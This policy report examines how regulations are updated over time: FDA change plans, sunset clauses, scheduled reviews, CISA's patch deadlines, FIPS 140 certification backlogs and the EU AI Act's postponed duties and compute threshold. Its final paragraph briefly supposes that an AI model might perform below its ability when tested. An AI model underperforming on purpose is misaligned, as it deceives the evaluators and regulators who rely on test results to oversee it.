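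Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans, though the exact number seems uncertain. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they thought manufacturers might be missing an opportunity to improve their devices. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7 per cent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 more in radiology in 2025.

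Those last two figures add up to more than 43, so at least one of the counts must be wrong or use a different definition. The radiology review found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans, which may explain the discrepancy.

Uptake may be low partly because a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* points out that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee their changes. The EU is nonetheless considering similar plans for medical devices, and its AI Act already requires no new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

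A plan also permits the manufacturer to update a device but does not necessarily require it to. The radiology review found no public summary that specified how far performance could drop before the manufacturer had to retrain its model. A manufacturer could have an approved plan and still leave an ageing model in use. The tests in the plan also stay fixed, so someone at the FDA still has to notice if they become too easy.

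### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, described at a conference a rule that would have benefited from one, according to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016). When manufacturers did not yet fully understand how to cast metal parts, regulators required extra metal as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement is still in force. With an expiry clause, the rule's supporters would have had to justify keeping it.

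Legislators often renew expiring laws with little change. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the others came up for renewal in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline seems to have helped by forcing a vote, but Congress had renewed the same power at earlier deadlines. The main difference in 2015 was that the public knew how the government was using the power.

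A rule can also lapse when hardly anyone wants it to. An American law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, as a budget dispute shut down the government. Congress revived it temporarily six weeks later. To prevent this, some legislators let a provision continue while officials consider its renewal, but then the expiry date has much less effect. The EU bans lead in most electronics but grants temporary exemptions. If someone applies to renew an exemption, it stays valid until the European Commission decides. Several exemptions that were supposed to end in July 2021 were still in force four years later.

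Applying expiry dates to every regulation would create a lot of work. In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that would have made most of its regulations expire unless staff assessed them, generally every ten years. The next administration withdrew the rule before it took effect, so it provides no evidence on whether staff would have improved the regulations or just renewed them in bulk.

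### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review leaves the rule in force but requires officials to reexamine it. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton told agencies to review their existing rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found that only Bush's effort had left a public account of what the agencies did.

McCray and colleagues looked for planned adaptation, which they defined as committing in advance to reconsider a rule and to gather new evidence for that decision. They collected 32 federal initiatives that were supposed to revisit old rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. They eliminated more than half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried out the initiatives, or because the changes were only minor. Of the rest, a few changed rules without seeking new evidence, and several others gathered evidence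 that nobody used. For example, the highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that the agency had then adjusted.

Five programmes were left, covering air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. In all five, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. Four of the programmes involved the National Academy of Sciences, an independent body. Where McCray and colleagues could trace the origin of planned adaptation, it came from outside the agency. For example, Congress made the accident investigators independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after a dispute over aircraft cargo doors that had failed in flight.

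McCray and colleagues looked for success stories and found only five among 32 programmes, which suggests that agencies rarely adopt planned adaptation. Their search was informal, so this is not a reliable estimate of how common the practice is. They also did not test whether the five programmes produced better rules than others.

Some researchers have considered the US air quality programme the most fully developed system for updating rules. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limit for each of six common pollutants every five years. EPA's scientists summarise the research, and outside specialists check the summary before officials consider a new limit. Congress also paid for extra research on airborne particles to inform upcoming reviews. EPA at first regulated particles of all sizes together. As studies linked the harm to smaller ones, it focused on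 particles under 10 micrometres across and later on those under 2.5. A formula could have tightened the original limit every year, but it would not have shown that EPA was measuring the wrong particles.

EPA has seldom kept to the five-year timetable. It set its first limits for the finest particles in 1997 and completed reviews in 2006, 2012 and 2020, after gaps of nine, six and eight years. By the formula for scheduled reviews, a gap of eight years instead of five adds 18 months to the average regulatory lag. The 2006 review tightened the daily limit, the 2012 review tightened the annual one, and the 2020 review changed neither. EPA then reconsidered the 2020 decision and lowered the annual limit in 2024. By contrast, it has kept its carbon monoxide limits through every review since 1971. A review that leaves a limit unchanged may still have worked, because the old limit is sometimes still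 right.

Two broader GAO studies reached different results. In 2007, GAO reported that reviews required by law most often led to no change, while voluntary reviews more often led to further action. In 2014, it found that about nine in ten completed reviews had led agencies to revise, clarify or remove text. But agencies had largely chosen which rules to review in that study, and they would naturally choose ones they already wanted to change. Legally required reviews also cover rules an agency would rather leave alone, so they are likely to end in no change more often.

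A review can also change a rule for reasons unrelated to new evidence. In 2012 the US government set fuel economy targets for cars up to 2025 and promised a review halfway through. In January 2017, days before a change of president, EPA concluded that its standards for the later years were still appropriate. In April 2018 it concluded that they were not, and in 2020 the government weakened them. Petrol had become cheaper than the government had expected in 2012, which was a good reason to look again. But the price had already fallen by the first decision, so the election explains the reversal better.

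### Power to amend an annex

Legislators can keep the principles of a law in its main text and put the details that will change in an annex, which an agency may amend. The European Commission often has this power, and the EU's AI Act grants it in several places. EU treaties limit the power to "non-essential" parts of a law, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block an amendment or revoke the power. An American agency's list of software flaws that attackers are exploiting works in a similar way.

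Letting an agency amend a list is much quicker than passing a new law, but people may still need years to comply. In March 2015 the European Commission added four chemicals used to soften plastics to the list of substances banned from electronics, and for most products the ban took effect in July 2019. The power to amend also doesn't help if the agency is too busy or too cautious to use it. Legislators can combine it with a scheduled review, so that officials must at least decide whether an amendment is due.

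### Private lawmakers and unstable rules

A private body that can revise a rule has some power to make law, although nobody elected it. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 2025 it upheld a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company estimates how much money the fund will need each quarter, and the Court accepted this because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has the final say. Under the FCC's rules, the charge based on that estimate takes effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days. American law therefore seems to let private bodies prepare updates, as long as an agency can stop them.

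A regulator's veto is less useful if the industry also controls the evidence. Representatives of the exchanges and FINRA run the committee in charge of the price limits. The SEC's refusal in 2024 showed that they cannot change the percentages alone, but they had decided what to study and how. An independent assessor, like those in the five programmes McCray and colleagues identified, would help with this. It would also help if a committee delayed, which may suit firms that profit from an old standard.

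Many standards bodies sell their documents, so people may have to pay to read rules they must obey. The bodies reply that sales pay for the experts' meetings and the editing. Courts have recently favoured free access. In 2023 a federal appeals court let a non-profit post standards that had become part of American law, and in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public should have access to four standards for toy safety. Free access seems right for anything legally binding, but if sales fall, governments may have to pay for more of the updating.

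Automatic updates also give the public less notice and fewer chances to comment. This matters little when an update only applies a fixed formula. Traders can comment on the price-limit formula when the exchanges propose it, and they don't need a hearing each time the limits are recalculated, which can be every 30 seconds. It matters more when an update involves a judgement about how much risk people should bear, because people who agree to a procedure may not agree to every result. For those updates, an agency could publish the new version a few months before it takes effect and suspend it if it draws serious objections.

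Companies often object that they cannot plan around rules that keep changing. Kenneth Oye, who co-wrote the planned-adaptation survey, said at the conference covered in IRGC's report that firms also fear each revision will make the rules stricter. Regulators worry that frequent changes will look arbitrary or undermine the original case for a rule. These concerns are reasons to announce the timetable early and give people time to comply. They are weaker reasons not to update at all, because the alternative is often a sudden change after a disaster, which is harder to plan for than a review with a known date.

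### Reinterpreting an old statute

Agencies can also keep up by reading an old statute differently. The Chevron doctrine made this fairly easy because courts deferred to agencies, even when an agency had changed its mind. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to work out the best reading themselves. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law was passed and has kept to it since. A reading devised for a new technology usually meets neither condition.

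In 2015 the FCC banned internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. It dropped the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2024. Each time, it reclassified internet service under definitions Congress wrote in 1996. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the restored ban, explaining that after *Loper Bright* it no longer had to defer to the agency's reading of the law.

Congress can still give an agency discretion explicitly, for example by letting it define a term or set whatever limit is "appropriate". Courts then check that the agency has stayed within its power and reasoned properly. An update mechanism that Congress writes into a statute, like the FDA's change plans, is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that an agency infers from an old law. The ruling causes the most trouble for agencies whose statutes predate the technology and include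 no way to update the rules.

### When automatic updating works

A rule that updates by formula needs a measurable quantity that tracks the rule's purpose. Share prices and inflation are suitable because people can measure them often and mostly agree on the result. The right width for a price limit is harder to measure, and the safe level of air pollution depends on research that nobody can reduce to an index. Both need scheduled reviews by people who can change the method as well as the number.

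People, including those who will lose by an update, also have to trust whoever makes it. They have more reason to if the updater has no stake in the result and publishes the data. A court or agency that can correct mistakes also helps, but if it has to approve every update from scratch, much of the time saved by automatic updating is lost.

Finally, someone must have a duty to act, and someone else must be able to enforce it. EPA began several of its air quality reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. McCray and colleagues also examined six promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and could not confirm that agencies had kept any of them.

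## Cybersecurity rules: fast lists and slow certification

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can give every civilian agency in the executive branch a new duty within a day by adding a software flaw to a public list. The agencies must then repair the flaw by a deadline. The US government is far slower to check encryption products, which are meant to protect the same computers from the same attackers. It approved a new standard for these products in March 2019, and more than seven years later hundreds of them were still waiting to be tested or reviewed.

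### How a flaw gets onto the list

Attackers often break in through flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, because the owner has not installed the patch. Tens of thousands of new flaws become public every year, too many for any agency to patch at once. But attackers had used less than 4 per cent of known flaws, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the list in November 2021. The usual severity scores did not help agencies find those few, because they measure how much damage a flaw could do, not whether anyone is exploiting it.

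CISA adds a flaw to the list only if it has a number in the international catalogue of software flaws, there is reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA's analysts search public reports every day, buy private intelligence and question the security companies that report attacks. The agency says it updates the list within 24 hours of getting the evidence.

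Under the 2021 directive, agencies had two weeks to repair a flaw after it was listed, or six months if its catalogue number dated from before 2021. CISA could set a shorter deadline in an emergency. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not repair a machine in time had to take it off the network.

CISA can do this without notice and comment because Congress has authorised its parent department to give other federal agencies binding directions on security. That authority does not let CISA use the list to set deadlines for a private hospital or bank, and even government contractors are bound only if their contracts require it.

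The list is late by design, since a flaw qualifies only after an attack. When attackers used a flaw, they did so on the day it became public in 42 per cent of cases and within two days in half, so an entry usually comes too late for the first victims and protects those whom attackers have not yet reached. The list omits flaws with no remedy, which may be the most dangerous of all, and flaws that attackers exploit without anyone noticing. If a listed flaw is inside another company's product, the agency has to wait for that company to supply its own patch.

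### Did agencies repair flaws faster?

The best comparison comes from *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), which used data on more than a million organisations from Bitsight, a security company that scans the internet for vulnerable machines. Federal agencies fixed 63 per cent more of the listed flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations, which were not obliged to meet it. The average gap was about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies were on time in 53.6 per cent of cases and other organisations in 34.2 per cent.

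The directive probably explains some of that gap, but the comparison can't show how much. Federal agencies are large, and Edwards found that large organisations generally repair listed flaws faster. CISA also scans agencies' networks and alerts them to what it finds, which would help even without a deadline. The study has no figures from before 2021 to show whether agencies were already ahead. It also covers only about a fifth of the list, because Bitsight can detect only flaws visible from outside.

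Edwards also found that half of all listed flaws were gone within 174 days of detection, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. This gap overstates the effect of listing, because nearly 60 per cent of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, against 30 per cent of the others, and organisations repair critical flaws sooner anyway. Among flaws of medium severity, listing made almost no difference.

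CISA's own figures are more favourable. CISA official Eric Goldstein testified in 2023 that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 per cent at civilian agencies, as The Record reported. He also said that agencies repaired listed flaws an average of nine days sooner than unlisted ones, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing machines. CISA's *Securing Federal Networks* states that agencies have repaired 99 per cent of the internet-facing listed flaws CISA has identified since the 2021 fiscal year. That last figure shows that agencies eventually repair nearly all of these flaws, but it doesn't measure how quickly they do so.

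Much of this information depends on a monitoring programme that collects data from the agencies' networks, and GAO has told CISA to fix problems with that data's quality. Some agencies have also fallen well short of federal policy. In September 2025, DOI OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk* (2025) reported that the department had left known flaws unrepaired.

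The 2021 directive did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The Stack's *US Agencies given two weeks to patch 100+ exploited vulns* noted that an earlier order had given agencies 45 days, but full compliance took two years. CISA can shorten the decision stage of regulatory lag to a day, but adoption still takes as long as the agencies' technicians need.

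### More flaws than people can patch

Repairs have recently slowed outside government. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 report on data breaches. According to CyberScoop, these organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

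Some of Verizon's data came from Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching flaws. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that the defenders did not get worse. They closed more flaws than in any earlier year, and their median time from detection to repair stayed at nine days. But the number of cases grew much faster, with Qualys counting 68.7 million instances of listed flaws on its customers' machines at the start of the four-year period and 527.3 million at the end. In 2025, 35 per cent of instances were still open four weeks after the flaw was listed, compared with 27 per cent in 2024.

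The nine days, the 43 days and Bitsight's 174 days are compatible because they were measured in different groups and in different ways. Qualys's customers have paid for help with patching, while Bitsight also scans organisations that may not know they have a problem. Some of the growth Qualys reports may also have ordinary causes. CISA almost never removes an entry, so its list gets longer even in a quiet year, and a company with more customers will find more flaws. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap, and Qualys has a commercial interest in selling it. Still, a deadline does little for an organisation that already has more urgent repairs than its staff can make.

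### The three-day deadline

In May 2026 Reuters reported that American officials were considering cutting the deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days because attackers had begun to use AI. CISA adopted that deadline on 10 June. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) quotes CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, Chris Butera, as telling reporters that "defenders cannot afford to take weeks." CISA (2026) also warned in its announcement that AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

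The new directive revoked the old one but kept the list. Being on it is now one of four risk factors. The others are that the machine is reachable from the public internet, that attackers can automate the attack, and that a successful attack gives them total control of the machine. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all 16 combinations, which reduce to these:

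| Risk factors present | Time to repair |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| Only a place on the list | 14 days |
| Only exposure to the internet, or only automation | 60 days |
| Only total control, or none | Next scheduled upgrade |

If a listed flaw with a three-day deadline gives an attacker total control, the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in. The agency can get more time by changing the factors that determine the deadline. For example, taking a machine off the public internet can extend the deadline from three days to 14.

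CISA is trying to get faster repairs from the same number of people by letting most repairs wait. According to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, CISA found that only about 1 per cent of agencies' flaws would need repair within three days and that more than 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Butera said CISA decided against a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. The accompanying guidance is stricter about the first steps. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, its timetable gives staff two hours from a listing to work out whether the urgent procedure applies, and 72 hours to finish a report on any break-in.

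*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The alert also objects that the guidance ignores flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, and flaws with no patch. The objection about flaws with no patch seems right. The one about unlisted flaws is only partly right, because an unlisted flaw now gets a three-day deadline if it has the other three risk factors, so an agency does not have to wait for an attack before acting.

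That improvement depends on someone rating each flaw. The new directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), says the agency publishes ratings for automation and control for every catalogued flaw. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found them for only 45.8 per cent of the flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own ratings, but the count may well be fair, since CISA's rating programme is only about two years old and the catalogue goes back decades. Agencies have to rate the remaining flaws themselves, and CISA lost many of its staff in 2025.

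Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well they comply. CISA was already setting short deadlines in October, when attackers exploited two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on 27 October that agencies had until 29 October to patch the flaws. PHP's developers had released the patches on 21 October, eight days before the deadline.

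The change also spread quickly to private companies that sell cloud computing to the government. These companies need certification from FedRAMP, a federal programme that had planned to make similar rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the start date forward to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. Any provider that still doesn't comply by then will lose its certification, a sanction that CISA never had against agencies.

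### How an encryption product gets its certificate

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Buyers can't judge its quality by looking, because badly encrypted data looks as scrambled as well-encrypted data. A product that picks predictable keys, for example, will seem to work until an attacker guesses one. The US government therefore requires its agencies to use encryption that an independent laboratory has tested against a standard called FIPS 140. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standard and runs the testing program with Canada's cybersecurity agency.

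The maker first decides which part of its product does the encrypting. This "module" may be a chip or a piece of software inside a phone or a web server. NIST's computers then send the module test inputs and compare its answers with the correct ones, to confirm that it carries out each encryption method properly. Next, a government-accredited private laboratory hired by the maker examines the design, documents and source code, and tests how the module protects its keys and what it does when something fails. The laboratory sends a report to government reviewers, who ask the laboratory about anything unclear. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate, normally valid for five years.

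NIST treats data encrypted with an uncertified product as "unprotected plaintext", as if nobody had encrypted it. This is literally false, since good encryption protects data whether or not anyone has certified it, but it makes more sense as a rule for buyers. Agencies can't tell good uncertified products from bad ones, and if the rule gave partial credit, every seller would have a reason to claim it.

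### Patched or certified

A certificate covers only the exact version the laboratory tested. When the maker fixes a flaw in the module, the fixed version has no certificate until the laboratory and NIST have reviewed the change. NIST offers a shorter review for changes that only fix a publicly known flaw, but someone still has to test the new version and write a report.

An agency can then face conflicting duties. If attackers begin to exploit a flaw in a certified module on a public website, CISA's directive may give the agency three days to install the patch. But the encryption rule requires a certified version, and the only certified version is the one under attack. Even a three-week review of the patched version would take seven times as long as the repair deadline allows.

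Installing the patch seems clearly better. The old certificate reflects what a laboratory knew when it tested the module, and the flaw is newer evidence that the laboratory missed something. In January 2025 FedRAMP adopted a policy that allows cloud providers to run updated versions of validated modules so that they can keep up with patches. But a patch can also introduce a mistake, and in encryption even a small mistake can be serious, so there is still reason to check the new version afterwards.

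### A new standard and a queue

The current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, replaced one from 2001. NIST began accepting products for it in September 2020, 18 months after approving the text. It scheduled certificates under the old version to move to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026. Agencies should not choose a product on that list for a new system, but they may keep one in an existing system if they decide the risk is acceptable.

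Six years was not enough. According to FedRAMP, in July 2026 the government was reviewing 285 modules, laboratories were testing another 234, and 614 vendors had a full certificate under the new standard. If each vendor held one certificate, NIST had issued an average of about nine a month since September 2020. The recent rate was probably higher, because the first approvals took a long time. But NIST would have had to approve more than 100 a month from 1 July to finish even the 285 modules in review by the deadline.

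FedRAMP offered three options to cloud providers whose new module was still waiting for certification. A provider could switch to another company's module that had a new certificate, which might mean rebuilding part of its service. It could also keep using its old module after the certificate was retired, or move to the new one before it was approved. FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not help" providers decide, and told those who chose either of the last two options to record the result as an open vulnerability.

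An old module's encryption is no weaker the day after its certificate retires than the day before. If a provider records the module as a vulnerability, the entry therefore reflects a delay in the certification queue as well as any real weaknesses the new standard was meant to remove, and a reader can't tell the two apart. If hundreds of providers do this at once, officials may also start to overlook entries that describe real dangers.

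### The limit on checking

A regulator can rewrite a standard in a few months, but if each product needs a certificate, practice changes only as fast as the regulator can check products. The wait for a product that joins the queue today is

months of waiting = products ahead of it / products finished per month

If NIST finished 20 modules a month, it would need about 14 months to clear the 285 in review, and 26 months to clear the laboratories' 234 as well, even if no other maker applied.

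The limit also determines how often a regulator can usefully change its standard. Suppose 1,000 products need certificates and reviewers finish 20 a month. If a new edition requires every product to reapply, it will take 50 months to reach them all. If the regulator publishes another edition after 36 months, only 720 products will have passed the earlier one, and the other 280 will either skip to the newest edition or fall further behind. Revising the standard every year would modernize the text but leave most products in use unchanged.

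Renewals make this worse. If certificates last five years, 1,000 certified products need 200 renewals a year, or nearly 17 a month. Reviewers who can finish 20 reviews a month then have time for only about three new products. The newest products, which may have the best security, wait longest.

Bacterial testing machines ran into the same problem because they had to be approved before people could use them. NIST's password advice avoided it because no one had to approve the advice before use. CISA's list also mostly avoids it, since agencies can install a patch at once and CISA scans afterwards to check. This lets some bad repairs through for a while but doesn't delay the good ones.

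### Shorter reviews and automatic tests

NIST has responded to the queue with interim validation. For some products, its reviewers rely more on the laboratory's report, do a shorter review of their own and issue a certificate for two years instead of five. This gets products to buyers sooner, but reviewers may miss mistakes that a full review would have caught. They are also relying more on a laboratory that the product's maker chose and paid.

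Interim certificates also postpone some of the work. If all 1,000 products in the example had two-year certificates, 500 would need another review each year, compared with 200 under five-year certificates. The policy therefore helps in the long run only if the shorter review takes less than 40 per cent of the effort of a full one, or if NIST uses the two years to build capacity. It makes most sense for a temporary surge like the one before September 2026.

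Automation could raise that capacity. Computers already run the tests of encryption methods, where each input has one right answer. NIST has been working with laboratories and manufacturers to automate more of the module's tests and to collect the evidence in a form that software can check. If a maker could rerun those tests after every patch, the conflict between patching and certification would mostly disappear for small changes. Judging whether a design leaves keys where an attacker could reach them is harder to automate. Human reviewers would still have to do that, but they might spend their time on it instead of checking whether documents are complete.

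A regulator could also hire more reviewers. This is simple but slow, because people who can examine encryption are scarce and private employers want them too. Or it could thoroughly check a random sample of products and let the makers of the rest declare that they comply. With 1,000 products and capacity for 240 reviews a year, each product would have about a one in four chance of being inspected in a given year. That may be enough to keep makers honest if they would lose their government business over a false declaration, but it is a poor choice where one bad product could expose secrets, because the exposure can't be undone.

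### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has put more of the continuing work on manufacturers. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network, from doorbells to operating systems. Makers of ordinary products assess their own compliance before sale. They must then deal with newly discovered flaws for a "support period" of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. They must supply security updates promptly and usually free of charge.

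Under the European law, an update that only makes a product more secure does not generally count as a substantial modification, so the maker can release it without a new assessment. The law regulates how the maker maintains the product across versions, whereas an American certificate for an encryption module covers one version. A five-year duty to repair flaws doesn't need rewriting when attackers find a new kind of flaw, but officials still have to judge whether a repair was good and fast enough.

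Most of these duties will not apply until 11 December 2027, but the duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. CISA has to piece together much of the same evidence from security companies, news reports and paid subscriptions. European officials may therefore learn of some attacks sooner, but they will not learn of any that the manufacturer has missed.

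Self-assessment keeps ordinary products out of a queue, but officials may find a careless manufacturer only after its products are in people's homes. The Act requires an outside assessment for some riskier products, such as firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic. Those products will need enough qualified assessors by December 2027, and their makers could face the same kind of wait as makers of American encryption modules.

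## AI rules: what their update provisions do when models change within months

The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act because companies did not have the standards they needed to comply. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or keep a medical device safe. The first of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them less than a month before that date.

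### Europe's postponed duties

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, delays two deadlines for high-risk AI systems. Systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the law's preamble, the deadlines moved because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

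A company that follows an official "harmonised standard" can presume that it complies with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write these standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The others are still in development.

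The delay therefore arose after the decision, as it did for American bacterial testing machines and encryption products. Here, however, the EU postponed the rule's starting date, so companies do not have to comply in the meantime. They avoid paying for compliance work that a later standard might make useless, but people affected by a faulty system wait longer for protection.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the duties are too demanding and that Brussels has only gained time. Supporters of the duties could agree with the second point, because a later date helps only if the standards are ready by then. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the two new dates. Legislators chose fixed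 dates instead. Companies can plan around these, but the same problem could recur in 2027 if the standards are not ready.

A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This gives developers some reason to leave old designs alone, much as American clearance rules gave makers of testing machines a reason to keep obsolete breakpoints. Competition will push most AI developers to update anyway, so the exemption matters more for systems whose buyers rarely compare products, such as software a company bought years ago to sort job applications.

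The same law also contains a quick update, a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must check each year whether the list of banned practices needs changing, but only legislators can change it. They were already amending the Act for other reasons, which probably helped them add the ban quickly.

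### A number nobody has changed

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold but may argue that its model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission can also designate a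 model trained with less computing power. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users and access to tools as possible grounds.

The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to an amendment, and either can extend that by another three. The Commission's power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

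The Commission does not seem to have used this power. The official text as of 27 July 2026 still has the original number. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that critics already saw the threshold as outdated and that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local companies. The Commission planned to brief governments that September. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

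More than 16 months have passed since the first of those reports, over five times the normal period for objections, so the legal procedure does not explain the delay. At METR's doubling time, the length of task that AI models can complete would have grown more than 20-fold over those months. "When necessary" sets no date, so it is hard to show that the Commission is late. The Commission's yearly check covers banned practices and high-risk uses but not the threshold, and the first general review of the Act is not due until August 2029.

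### Which way the threshold should move

The Commission may also be hesitating because the threshold is now both too low and too high. As chips improve and budgets grow, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, so the threshold includes models that are no longer among the most advanced. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so the threshold misses models as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023.

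If the computing needed for a fixed level of capability halves every h months, then after t months it is

computing needed = original amount × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every year. A capability that took 10^25 operations in mid-2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 by mid-2026. A regulator would have to lower its threshold to an eighth of its original value to keep covering that capability, but raise it to cover only the leading models.

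Article 51 gives both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to change the threshold, but does not settle whether it is more important to cover the most advanced models or every model capable enough to be dangerous. The phrase "state of the art" supports raising the threshold. But if a model could help someone build a weapon in 2023, an equally capable model is just as dangerous in 2026 unless defences have improved. Two thresholds with different duties would serve both aims, and the Commission has said that it can add thresholds as well as adjust the existing one.

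Developers can also add capability after the main training run. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found substantial recent gains from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Post-training is further training that improves a finished model, for example at reasoning. The EU counts post-training operations towards the total, but they can add far more capability per operation than the original training did.

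The Chinese company DeepSeek provides an example. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that its R1 model, released in January 2025, showed how post-training could produce strong reasoning. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

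6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU's threshold, and R1's extra training probably left it well below the line.

The computing a model uses while answering doesn't count. Prabhakar and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of equally good answers fell more than 280-fold over the two years to late 2024. For the price of one answer in 2022, a user could get 280 similar ones two years later and pick the best. Connecting a model to a web browser or letting it run programs also makes it more capable without new training.

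### The threshold as a first filter

Even so, regulators have good reason to keep a computing threshold to decide which models to examine first. They can test a model only once it exists, but its developer knows before training begins how much computing the training will use, because the developer has to reserve the chips. Regulators can check the developer's figure against purchases and cloud bills. The figure also doesn't depend on how a tester words a question or on whether the model performs below its ability.

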